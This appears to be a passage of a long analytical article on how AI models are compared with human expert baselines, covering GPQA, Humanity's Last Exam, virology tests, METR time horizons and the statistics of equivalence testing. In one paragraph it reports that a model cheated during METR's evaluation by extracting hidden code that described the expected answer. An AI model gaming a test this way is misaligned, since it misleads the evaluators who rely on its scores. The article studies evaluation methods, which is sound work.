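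The average also hid large differences between subjects. The o1 model scored 92.8% in physics, 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. If the experts had scored 70% in every subject, o1 would have beaten only the physicists.

Models now score well above either figure. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives the top score as 96.3%, for GPT-6 Astra, and Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* has retired the test because scores are so close to the maximum. GPT-6 Astra got about seven questions wrong, and some of those may be errors in the official answers. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* flagged six of 165 Diamond questions on which stronger models tend to agree on an answer other than the official one. However, the paper assumes the official answers are right and suggests that well-designed wrong options fooled the models.

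A model can take longer to count as "expert level" when the human baseline is the best expert's score. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions with diagrams and tables, OpenAI described o1, which scored 78.2%, as competitive with human experts. Stanford HAI compares models with the best human expert, who scored 88.6%. In February 2026, the leading model was still 0.4 points below that.

### What if the questions are the ones models got wrong?

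Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, has the opposite filter. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the question writers, reports that contributors first had to try each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. They also had to try questions without images on two more OpenAI models. A question with a short written answer went forward only if every model got it wrong. For multiple-choice questions, one model could be right, because it might have guessed. About 13,000 questions from more than 70,000 attempts passed, and human reviewers then reduced the number further.

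This pushed the models' scores very low. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6%. About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice with at least five options, so someone who guessed at random on those and left the rest blank would score at most 4.8% on average.

For most questions, the filter required the models to score zero. They scored above zero when tested again because their answers vary from run to run, so a model that fails a question once will sometimes get it right on another try. This is regression to the mean, and the paper warns that small gains near zero are weak evidence of progress.

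A later model also benefits because the filter didn't target its particular weaknesses. Suppose two equally good models, A and B, each answer 500 of 1,000 questions correctly, including 100 that the other misses. If the makers keep only the 500 questions that A missed, A scores 0% and B scores 20%. If B came out a year after A, the test would show a 20-point gain even though B is no better than A.

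The real effect seems to be smaller. DeepSeek R1, which wasn't used as a filter, scored 8.5% on the text-only questions, barely more than o1's 8.0% on the whole test. Claude 4 Sonnet, a later model, got 7.8%. Regression to the mean alone could explain its 3.7-point gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but GPT-5's 25.3% is too high to explain that way. Either GPT-5 was much better than o1 at these questions, or it had been helped by training on them, since they were public by then. The paper lists later models separately because they might have trained on the questions.

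Stanford HAI reports that the top score rose in one year from under 10% to 38.3% in 2025. Models released in 2026 have probably scored higher. The filter made the starting score artificially low, so saying that scores have quadrupled would exaggerate the improvement.

Keeping the questions that models got wrong also keeps questions whose official answer is wrong, because a model that answers one of these correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong official answer and the models were marked wrong on all of them. Those 2,100 questions would make up 16% of the 13,000 that passed this filter.

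Reviewers should catch some of these, but the organizers didn't expect them to check every solution in full. After students from leading US universities audited 200 questions, the organizers estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the official answers, so even a perfect system might score only about 85%. In a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, the rate was about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question.

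The paper says the low scores show a gap between models and "the expert human frontier", but it didn't measure that frontier by giving the test to a group of experts. Nearly 1,000 contributors wrote the questions, and each presumably knows the answers to their own. A human baseline of 100% would therefore combine all the contributors, each answering questions in their own specialty, although any one of them would get most of the other questions wrong.

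### How well do virologists do on their own subject?

Evaluators also test specialist knowledge for safety reasons, since advice that helps a virologist do research could help someone cause harm. In April 2025 the nonprofits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems in laboratory work. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own experience. After review, editing and tests on non-experts, 322 questions remained, 221 of which include an image.

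SecureBio then asked virologists to answer questions they hadn't written or reviewed, in areas they considered their specialties, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025). With internet access, the virologists averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. On the set of questions each virologist answered, o3 outscored 94% of them. The Center for AI Safety's *An Expert Virology Benchmark* adds that all but one of the frontier models in the study beat the human average.

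The published percentiles suggest that 36 virologists probably took part. AI Frontiers reports that GPT-4o beat 53% of them and Gemini 1.5 Pro 67%, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was in the 75th percentile and o1 in the 89th. Together with o3's 94%, these figures match 19, 24, 27, 32 and 34 people out of 36, and no smaller group fits all five. If there were 36, o3 would beat between 81% and 99% of similar virologists, with 95% confidence.

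This baseline avoids GPQA's problem because the virologists' answers didn't decide which questions stayed in the test. Matching questions to specialties also rules out the objection that the experts were working outside their field. People may overstate their specialties, but these virologists would have to be very weak in theirs to explain why o3 scored twice as high as they did.

The 22.1% probably understates how well virologists solve problems in their own laboratories. Many questions came from unusual difficulties that one contributor had faced and other virologists may never have met. Doctors' results vary from case to case for a similar reason. Testing the questions on non-experts probably also removed easier ones that nearly every specialist would have answered correctly.

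Models had a much smaller advantage, or none, on some other biology tests. AI Frontiers reports that o3 scored 78% on ProtocolQA, a test about common laboratory procedures, and experts averaged 79%. On the harder BioLP-bench, o4-mini scored 34% and experts 38%. A model can therefore far outperform specialists on unusual problems but only roughly match scientists on common ones.

Developers still use the virology baseline. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, compares the Beam model with it on the test's 101 text-only questions. Experts had averaged 21.1%, and Beam scored 52%, tying for third among 13 models. With so few questions, Beam's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, but its lead over the experts is three times that. The report says the result doesn't apply to the full test, which includes questions with images.

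### How precise is a line drawn from twelve people?

A developer that wants to base safety decisions on such a test has to choose a threshold score. Twelve scientists with PhDs took OpenAI's own test of laboratory troubleshooting as a human baseline. OpenAI uses their 80th percentile as its threshold, so a model has to outscore about four in five of them to reach it.

In a group of twelve, the 80th percentile is close to the third-best score. If the twelve were a random sample of their profession, we can calculate where that score is likely to fall in the profession as a whole. The third-best score is below the profession's 70th percentile only if at least ten of the twelve people are. The chance of that is:

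66 × 0.7¹⁰ × 0.3² + 12 × 0.7¹¹ × 0.3 + 0.7¹² = 0.25

The three terms are the chances that exactly ten, eleven or twelve people are below the 70th percentile. The same calculation gives an 11% chance that the line is above the 90th percentile. The 95% range for the line runs from the 52nd percentile to the 95th. OpenAI intended the line to mark the top fifth of scientists, but it could be about an average scientist's score or a score that only one in twenty would reach.

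Suppose scientists' scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points. The true 80th percentile is then about 8 points above the average, but an estimate from twelve people could be anywhere from the average to 16 points above it. Getting within 10 percentile points of the intended level would take about 60 scientists, and within 5 about 250.

Luck also tends to make the line too high, because it spreads out people's scores. If the test's reliability is 0.5, the line corresponds to the 88th percentile of true scores. A model can take the test many times, which averages out most of the luck in its score, but the line it has to beat still includes the humans' luck.

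The choice of percentile can matter as much as these errors. All five models listed above beat the median virologist on the Virology Capabilities Test, but only o1 and o3 would have passed a threshold at the 80th percentile. The *Beam Model Technical Report* uses lower baselines, the experts' average on that test and the median on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. SecureBio reports that a score of 31% is enough to beat the median biologist on the latter test.

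AI Frontiers criticizes developers for setting thresholds so high that real virology experts would fall below them. The criticism is reasonable, because a scientist at the 40th percentile of the profession already knows enough to do serious damage, and a model with the same knowledge could pass it on to huge numbers of people. The best argument for a high threshold is that a written test may overstate how much practical help a model gives. If it does, a developer that set its threshold at the expert median would treat a model as dangerous before it could give much help.

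### Does passing mean a model can help in a real laboratory?

AI Frontiers argues that the virology test is a reasonable stand-in for useful laboratory ability because its questions come from problems that scientists faced in the lab. Its questions are closer to practical work than textbook questions are. A model that passes can diagnose many problems from a description, often better than a specialist with a search engine.

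But the person who wrote the question has already noticed that something went wrong and worked out which details matter. A beginner may not notice the problem, or may leave out the detail that explains it. Even with a correct answer, someone still needs the equipment and manual skill to carry it out. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* similarly warns that a high score on Humanity's Last Exam wouldn't by itself show that a model can do research on its own.

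The written format also puts the human experts at a disadvantage. In a laboratory, a virologist who isn't sure what went wrong can repeat a step, run a control or ask a colleague. Specialists who get 22% of the questions right on the written test may eventually solve most of the same problems in practice. A model's lead on the test could therefore be much larger than its advantage over a specialist in the laboratory.

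Researchers could directly measure how much an AI system helps beginners in practice by giving some of them the system and others only a search engine, then comparing how well they carry out harmless laboratory tasks. Comparing the system with experts can't show this.

A low score can be misleading too, because models often refuse questions about pathogens. The *Beam Model Technical Report* advises reading a model's accuracy on the questions it answered alongside its overall accuracy and refusal rate. If a model refuses half the questions and gets 60% of the rest right, its overall score is 30%, just below the 31% that beats the median biologist on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. Without refusals, the model might outscore that biologist, and anyone who got around the refusals would have access to its answers.

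## What happens when human time or effort is the yardstick?

Some evaluators compare AI systems with people using the time people need for a task rather than the number of questions each gets right. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses people's working times to calculate a "time horizon" for each model. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the model usually needs much less time than the person.

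### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) started with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking the shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

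The researchers timed people on most of the tasks. The length of each of these tasks is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours, not the ordinary average of 2.5.

Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, and software scored the attempts. Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to each model's results:

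chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)^β)

The fit finds the values of the time horizon and β that best match the results. When a task's length equals the horizon, the chance of success is 50%. A larger β makes success fall faster as tasks get longer.

GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its curve gives a 76% chance of success on tasks a quarter of that length and 24% on tasks four times as long. The chance reaches 80% only for tasks of about 26 minutes or less. These percentages are averages over very different tasks. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

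### How long are the latest horizons?

GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019, and o3 reached 110 minutes in 2025. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every seven months over that period. In March 2026, Cotra reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that "measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". The suite has too few long tasks for METR to measure the task length at which a strong model's success rate falls to 50%. When METR (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks, only 31 were eight hours or longer, and METR had measured human times for just five of those.

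Cheating also complicated METR's June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating attempts. The model had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup (METR, 2026). In one task, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

METR published new results on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models still did worse on work that requires judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

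### Whose time is it?

The people METR times, whom it calls baseliners, are professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks and got only about three successful attempts per task.

Witkin also criticizes the pay of $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, because people who worked slowly earned more in wages. The bonuses partly offset this. Anyone who succeeded received half their hourly rate for the average time people spent on the task, and the fastest person also received their full rate for that time. If a baseliner earns $80 an hour and the average is five hours, finishing in four hours instead of six loses $160 in wages, but being fastest earns $400. Hurrying therefore pays if it raises the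 chance of being fastest by more than 40 percentage points. Someone who was already behind had little reason to hurry, so the scheme probably lengthened some times, though it's hard to say by how much.

Unfamiliarity with the work may matter more than pay. In a small experiment on METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained the code. At that ratio, 12 hours of a contractor's work would take a maintainer 40 minutes to 2.4 hours. The gap is probably smaller on METR's test tasks, which need little background knowledge. METR says its times describe a new hire or freelancer. That makes them a fair comparison for a model that is also new to the project, but not a good basis for predicting when a model could replace an experienced employee.

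Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR lacks a usable human time for 29% of its 228 tasks and relies on an expert's estimate instead. In a note on sources of error, METR calculated that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the task's true length, compared with a factor of three for single human attempts. The same calculation implies that the geometric mean of three attempts would be within a factor of about 1.8 equally often.

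Some estimates also came from people with a financial interest in them. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a task, supplied by the contributor, that no baseliner completed. METR estimated its length mainly from the hours reported by a tester the contributor had hired, and both earned more if the number was higher. The contributor says they were honest, but METR's data listed the easy version at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

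### How counting only successes shortens tasks

On tasks longer than a minute, 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, and METR used only those to set task lengths. METR explains that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. For instance, if someone gives up after 20 minutes because of a software fault, that doesn't show how long the task takes.

But METR also let baseliners drop tasks that were going badly and usually stopped them at eight hours, so slow workers were more likely to be left out. In the invented data below, four people attempt three tasks with an eight-hour limit. Everyone needs three times as long for task B as for task A, and six times as long for task C.

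| Task | Hours each person would need | Mean of all four | Mean of those who finish | Mean if each failure counts as 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| B | 3, 6, 9, 18 | 7.3 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| C | 6, 12, 18, 36 | 14.7 | 6.0 | 7.4 |

All means are geometric. Only the fastest person finishes task C, so its measured length is less than half its true length. This is the familiar mistake of using the same results to pick experts and to score them. It makes people look faster than they are, which makes the models' horizons too short.

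Leaving out failures can also distort the trend. Task C is six times as long as task A but appears only 2.4 times as long. If a model's horizon grew from A's length to C's, it would have doubled 2.6 times, but the measured lengths would show only 1.3 doublings.

Counting each failure as eight hours corrects only part of the error, because the people who failed needed longer than that. Survival analysis, a method for data in which some people haven't finished when the clock stops, can estimate how much longer. METR agrees that using it would increase estimated task lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

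METR estimates that different conventions for human times could also change horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. For example, using ordinary averages instead of geometric means would raise average times by about 25%.

### Why was the baseliners' own horizon only 1.5 hours?

Fitting the same logistic curve to the baseliners' success rates gives them a 50% horizon of 98 minutes, although METR was willing to pay for attempts of up to eight hours. Taken literally, this means professionals usually fail at tasks that take professionals two hours.

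This can happen because only successful attempts determine a task's length. If one person in four completes a task, and does so in three hours, it counts as a three-hour task with a human success rate of 25%.

METR doesn't regard 98 minutes as the limit of human ability. Besides the irrelevant failures, it has said that the baseliners weren't motivated enough to persist. They could drop a difficult task without the consequences an employee might face.

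Critics reply that METR's 50% threshold is then unrelated to how reliable people are. They propose finding the task length at which each model's success rate equals the baseliners'. GPT-5's 50% horizon of 137 minutes was already longer than the humans' 98 minutes. But its success rate fell faster as tasks got longer, so people were more reliable on tasks longer than about 4.5 hours. Measured by this crossover point, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every seven months on METR's measure over the same period.

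The crossover point depends on the difference between the slopes of the human and model curves, so it becomes very unstable when the curves are nearly parallel. For Claude Opus 4.5, it was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The human curve used for that estimate implies a 22% success rate on 16-hour tasks. If better-motivated people succeeded on half of those tasks, the crossover would be at 36 minutes.

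The assumption of stronger human performance has less effect on the projected date when AI becomes more reliable than people at every task length, delaying it by less than a year. But that projection uses a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity on a particular date, so it assumes that AI will catch up. Opus 4.5 appears to have succeeded more often than METR's baseliners across the task lengths in its suite, but the data don't show that it would beat engineers with a strong reason to finish.

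### Errors in the level and errors in the trend

An error that multiplies every task length by the same factor changes the horizons but not their growth rate. If better experts needed only a fifth of the time on every task, every horizon would shrink to a fifth. With horizons doubling every seven months, models would reach any given horizon about 16 months later.

Witkin argues that the trend could be wrong too, because specialists' speed advantage may be much larger on long tasks than on short ones. If they were five times as fast on eight-hour tasks but no faster on one-minute tasks, with the advantage growing steadily in between, the range between those two lengths would shrink from 8.9 doublings to 6.6. A doubling time of seven months would then become about 9.5 months.

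ErnestScribbler's results suggest that the trend is fairly robust in practice. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

The same reanalysis partly addresses another of Witkin's objections, that METR's confidence intervals leave out uncertainty about the human times. Including that uncertainty widened the models' intervals by only 14%, although Witkin had expected it to be enormous, because random errors largely cancel out across many tasks. But a bias in who attempted which task wouldn't cancel out. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest baseliners, the human times for those tasks would be too short, and ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

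Some of the longest tasks have long recorded times partly because of bad luck or a high estimate, so as a group they are probably shorter than recorded, an effect known as regression to the mean. METR's rough correction for this cuts the best models' horizons by about 30%, though the plausible range runs from no cut to 60%. A 30% cut would take Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 8.4. Weaker models rarely succeed at the longest tasks, so their horizons would change less, and the recent trend would be slower.

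Estimated times matter more now than they did in the original 2025 analysis. When the task contributor removed every task with an estimated time from that analysis, the trend hardly changed, probably because models nearly always failed those tasks. The best models now succeed at many long tasks, so a consistent error in the estimates could make progress look faster or slower than it is.

Even if human times were measured perfectly, multiplying task length by a given factor wouldn't always add the same difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for models. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some doublings may represent more progress than others, though Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons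 have grown exponentially.

### Computing time as the yardstick

TasteVal, the October 2026 test of experiment design, measures effort by the computing time used to reach a score. Two runs rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare how much computing time each took to reach the lower of the two final scores. The factor of 2.3 for Opus 5.5 is like taking about 17 hours to reach a score that took the experts 40 hours.

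On each task, the human baseline uses the least computing time anyone needed to reach a given score. If one researcher was quicker to 60 points and another was the only one to reach 80, the baseline uses the first researcher's time for 60 and the second's for 80. It can therefore be better than any single attempt.

This makes the baseline harder to beat than a typical expert. Suppose the computing time that experts need has a standard deviation of one doubling. The better of two people is on average 0.56 standard deviations ahead of the mean, as calculated earlier, so they need about 68% of the typical time. Against a typical expert, the factor for Opus 5.5 would be about 3.4 instead of 2.3. With three people per task, it would be about 4.1. The spread is invented, and a different one would change the size of the bias, but the baseline would still be harder to beat than a typical expert.

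The 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37 doesn't fully reflect uncertainty about the humans. To calculate it, Jaffe and Sherburn repeatedly drew new random samples of the tasks and the models' runs but kept the human results fixed. Sampling the tasks does capture some of the variation between human attempts indirectly. The 24 people made one attempt each, so every task had its own small group, and an unusually good attempt lowers the model's factor on that task. But eight tasks are too few to measure this variation well.

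The interval doesn't account for any weakness that all 24 people shared. If another group of experts needed 13% less computing time on every task, the lower end would fall to 1, and the result would count as parity. The unfamiliar setup may have put the researchers at some disadvantage. An automatic monitor rejected about 5.6 of the 49 experiments proposed in an average baseline run, compared with 0.5 of 24 for Opus 5.5. Most of the rejected human proposals were too vague, and the rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten hours of computing than in the first ten. However, rejected proposals didn't use up computing time, so they probably had little effect on the human results.

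Converting a comparison between models into a comparison with humans adds more uncertainty. Opus 5.5 was too strong for a direct comparison with the humans to work well, so Jaffe and Sherburn compared it with an earlier model, Opus 5.0, and used other models to convert the result. For example, if those other models have a factor of 0.8 against the humans and 0.4 against Opus 5.0, then Opus 5.0 counts as twice as efficient as the humans, and a model with a factor of 1.15 against Opus 5.0 gets 2.3 against the humans. The actual conversion rate varied up to ninefold between tasks, though the interval includes uncertainty about this rate.

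Human and model results are also comparable only under the same conditions. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the factor for Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. But the humans in the baseline had been able to check their scores and might also have done much worse otherwise, so 0.54 is a lower bound on how the model would compare with experts who also lacked the scoring method.

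Opus 5.5's advantage looks much smaller when measured by final scores. With the starting solution set at 0 and the expert baseline at 1, it averaged 1.14, with an interval from 1.01 to 1.31. Improvements late in a run are often small and take a lot of computing time, so a slightly better score can correspond to a large saving. The trend also depends on the measure. Final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear sign of the recent acceleration in efficiency.

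## How should an expert baseline be chosen and checked?

Evaluators have to make the most important choices about an expert baseline before any expert sees a task. Many researchers skip the baseline. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of papers on tests for language models, found that 146 presented a human baseline and 305 didn't.

### Whom is the claim about?

The first step is to write down which people the claim refers to. A model that beats "virologists" may have beaten doctoral students, heads of laboratories or anyone who replied to a recruitment email. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives an invented example of a good description: 15 people with doctorates in four named fields and 4 to 28 years of experience, 13 of them based in the US. Those details let readers judge whether the result is likely to hold for experts elsewhere.

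The evaluator also has to decide which tasks the claim covers. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. One model can clearly outperform another on the benchmark without the data showing which would do better on new questions. A claim that a model is "expert-level at virology" covers new questions too, so its margin of error must allow for luck in which questions the test includes.

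### Select on some tasks, score on others

Scoring experts on new tasks, rather than the ones used to select them, keeps selection from inflating the baseline. Suppose 40 qualified people apply and the evaluator wants the best 12. The applicants' true scores have a standard deviation of 12 points. On any single task, luck and each person's particular strengths add variation with a standard deviation of 40 points. If everyone takes the same 20 screening tasks, the reliability of their average scores is 144 ÷ (144 + 1,600 ÷ 20), or 0.64. The top 12 will average about 17 points above the whole group on those tasks but only about 11 points above it on new ones, so using their screening scores would inflate the baseline by about six points.

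Screening takes a lot of work, though. Testing 40 people on 20 tasks each takes 800 attempts, while scoring 12 people on 20 new tasks takes 240. If candidates already have a long scored record, as chess players and tournament forecasters do, the evaluator can use it to choose among them. Otherwise it may be better to skip the screening, recruit people who have recently done similar work, and call them practitioners rather than the best in their field.

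The evaluator should then retest some people on another day, with new tasks, to estimate reliability. Splitting one session's tasks in half avoids a second session, but someone who was tired throughout will do badly on both halves, which will look like low skill. Testing AI systems only once causes a similar problem. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a paper on tests that AI models grade, warns that "a single-run design cannot compute its own noise floor".

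The retest should include some applicants who missed the cut. The 12 who made it are too few and too alike to give a good estimate of the correlation. A correlation of 0.64 among 12 people has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.9, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for all 40 applicants. Retesting both groups also shows whether the screening selected the better people.

### Give both sides the same conditions

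Experts and AI systems should have the same instructions, tools, time and answer format where possible, because a difference in conditions can look like a difference in ability. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* gives an example from the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI reported that o1 and o3 both scored 59% when each question asked for a single correct answer. When SecureBio asked for every correct answer, as it recommends, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. Virologists scored 22% on this harder version, so comparing their score with OpenAI's figure would make o3's lead look like 37 percentage points instead of 22.

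Experts also need a reason to try. In *STREAM*'s invented example, they earn $200 an hour plus bonuses for scores above 60%, 70% and 80%, and rate their own effort afterward.

Whether experts should be allowed to use AI depends on the claim the baseline is meant to test. A baseline without AI shows whether a system can do an unaided expert's work, while one with AI shows whether an expert still adds anything. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests how well language models build AI agents, let its human participants use Claude Opus 4.8, the model they were competing against. Two people attempted each task, with a soft limit of four hours. The better of the two beat the model's average on most tasks, but neither the people nor the model were consistently ahead overall.

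Banning baseline participants from using AI is becoming harder, as METR (2026) found when it repeated an experiment on how much AI speeds up programmers. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for that reason. One participant finished none of the tasks in the no-AI condition. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

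Evaluators who choose the tasks themselves avoid missing tasks, but some experts may still decline to work without AI. Programmers who still agree to do so may be unusually good at it, or they may be behind on current methods, so the bias could go either way. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay. If the budget allows, evaluators can randomly assign each expert some tasks with AI and some without, and report both averages.

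### How many experts and how many tasks?

If every expert does every task, the variance of the group's average score is:

person variance ÷ people + task variance ÷ tasks + residual variance ÷ (people × tasks)

The residual is the variation left after accounting for each person's skill and each task's difficulty. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) applies the same rule to automated tests, dividing each source of variance by the number of things the test averages over.

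Suppose 12 experts, recruited without screening, do the same 20 tasks. The standard deviations are 12 points for people, 25 for tasks and 40 for the residual. The variance of the average is 144 ÷ 12 + 625 ÷ 20 + 1,600 ÷ 240, or about 49.9, so the standard error is about 7.1 points. Doubling the number of experts reduces it to 6.4, and doubling the number of tasks reduces it to 5.6. With only 20 tasks, adding experts could never reduce it below 5.6.

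Researchers often worry more about having too few people than too few tasks. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* criticizes brain-imaging studies for this. Most researchers would distrust a comparison of five people with five others, but many accept equally small samples of stimuli, such as the images participants see.

An evaluator can also reduce the standard error without adding attempts by using fewer experts and more tasks. Going from 12 experts doing 20 tasks each to eight doing 30 each keeps the total at 240 attempts but lowers the standard error from 7.1 to 6.7. Very small groups, though, give a poor estimate of how much experts differ.

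When tasks are long, each person may not be able to attempt all of them. People in TasteVal worked a median of 67 hours on one task, so doing all eight would take more than three months of full-time work. Jaffe and Sherburn instead had different people attempt each task. They report that the choice of tasks was the largest source of uncertainty, because a model's results often differed by orders of magnitude between tasks.

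### What cancels when both sides do the same tasks?

If the 20 tasks happen to be unusually hard, both the experts and the AI system will probably score lower than usual, and the gap between them will change less than either score. In generalizability theory, effects that shift everyone's scores equally therefore count as error in a score but not in a comparison between scores (*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, 2026).

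How much cancels depends on whether people and AI find the same tasks hard. The table uses the standard deviations above. It assumes that the AI's scores also vary by 25 points between tasks and that the AI is run enough times to average out the luck in its score.

| Standard error of | 12 experts, 20 tasks | 24 experts, 20 tasks | 12 experts, 40 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The experts' average | 7.1 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
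| The gap, if human and AI task scores are unrelated | 9.0 | 8.5 | 6.8 |
| The gap, if their correlation is 0.81 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| The gap, if their correlation is 1 | 4.3 | 3.1 | 3.9 |

The correlation between human and AI scores in *AppSci-Bench* was about 0.81. At that level, adding experts helps as much as adding tasks. But NIST found only a weak relationship between how hard GPQA Diamond's question writers thought a question was and how hard it was for 22 language models. The writers may have misjudged what people find hard, or different questions may be hard for people and models. Evaluators should measure the correlation on their own tasks before assuming that much of the error cancels when they compare the two scores.

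A grader may be biased toward one side's style even when both sides do the same tasks, and adding tasks won't average out that bias. *Ask Which, Not How Good* shows that only adding graders reduces this error, provided they don't all share the bias.

### When are an AI system and the experts equal?

The lack of a statistically significant difference does not establish parity, because a small or noisy test can miss a large difference. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) recommends equivalence testing, which checks whether the data rule out any difference large enough to matter.

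The evaluator first chooses a margin, such as five points either way. The usual method, two one-sided tests, then checks whether the AI could be more than five points better or more than five points worse than the experts. If the tests reject both possibilities at the 5% level, the AI and the experts count as equivalent within five points. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies inside the margin. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, advises setting the margin in advance, since anyone who has seen the interval can pick a margin that fits it.

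Suppose the AI is two points ahead of the experts and the standard error of the gap is 4.3, as it is with 12 experts and 20 tasks when both sides find the same tasks hard. The 90% interval for the gap runs from about −5 to 9 points. This result is inconclusive because the interval includes zero, so there is no clear difference, but extends well beyond five points, so the AI could be much better than the experts.

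Adding tasks alone couldn't fix this, because with only 12 experts, the differences between people leave a standard error of about 3.5 points however many tasks they do. That makes the 90% interval at least 11 points wide, so it can't fit inside a margin of five points either way, which is 10 points wide in total. If the two sides were truly equal, an evaluator would need about 77 experts on the 20 tasks for an 80% chance of showing that they are within five points of each other. For a margin of 10 points either way, about 20 experts would be enough.

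The margin should reflect the smallest difference that would change a decision. Tomek and colleagues give an example from drug regulation, where the 90% interval for the ratio between two drugs' measurements must fall between 0.80 and 1.25. GPT-6 Astra's factor of 1.60 on TasteVal would easily fail that test, because its published 95% interval of 0.77 to 3.02 implies a 90% interval of roughly 0.86 to 2.7. The model could be slightly less efficient than the expert baseline or well over twice as efficient.

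Very large tests can have the opposite problem of detecting a difference that is real but too small to matter. The two sides are then statistically different but still equivalent within the margin.

Some decisions depend on only one end of the interval. A clinic replacing a human service with an AI needs evidence that the AI isn't worse by more than the margin, and it doesn't matter if the AI is much better. A developer that wants to rule out dangerous expert-level ability needs evidence that its model performs worse than the experts, so an inconclusive result isn't enough.

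### What should evaluators publish?

Evaluators should publish every expert's score on every task, with names removed. Readers can then calculate the median, a percentile or the best of three, and see whether one outstanding person or one odd task determined the result. Outsiders could recheck METR's time horizons and ForecastBench's human lead only because the data were public.

Evaluators should also use the same rule to choose human and AI attempts. *STREAM* expects developers to report a model's best score as well as its average in most cases, because even one dangerous answer can do harm. The fair comparison for a model's best of ten runs is the best of ten human attempts. Dropping failed attempts can also favor one side. *AppSci-Bench* compared each human attempt with the average of three successful model runs, which overstates how well the model usually does if other runs failed.

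*STREAM*, which was refined with feedback from 23 outside experts, has 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological tests of AI. A report can get full, half or no credit for each. To get half credit for a human baseline, it must state the number of experts, their qualifications and scores, the time allowed and the resources they could use. For full credit, it must also state how the evaluators recruited and motivated the experts, how long the experts spent, the margin of error, and any important differences between the human and AI tests.

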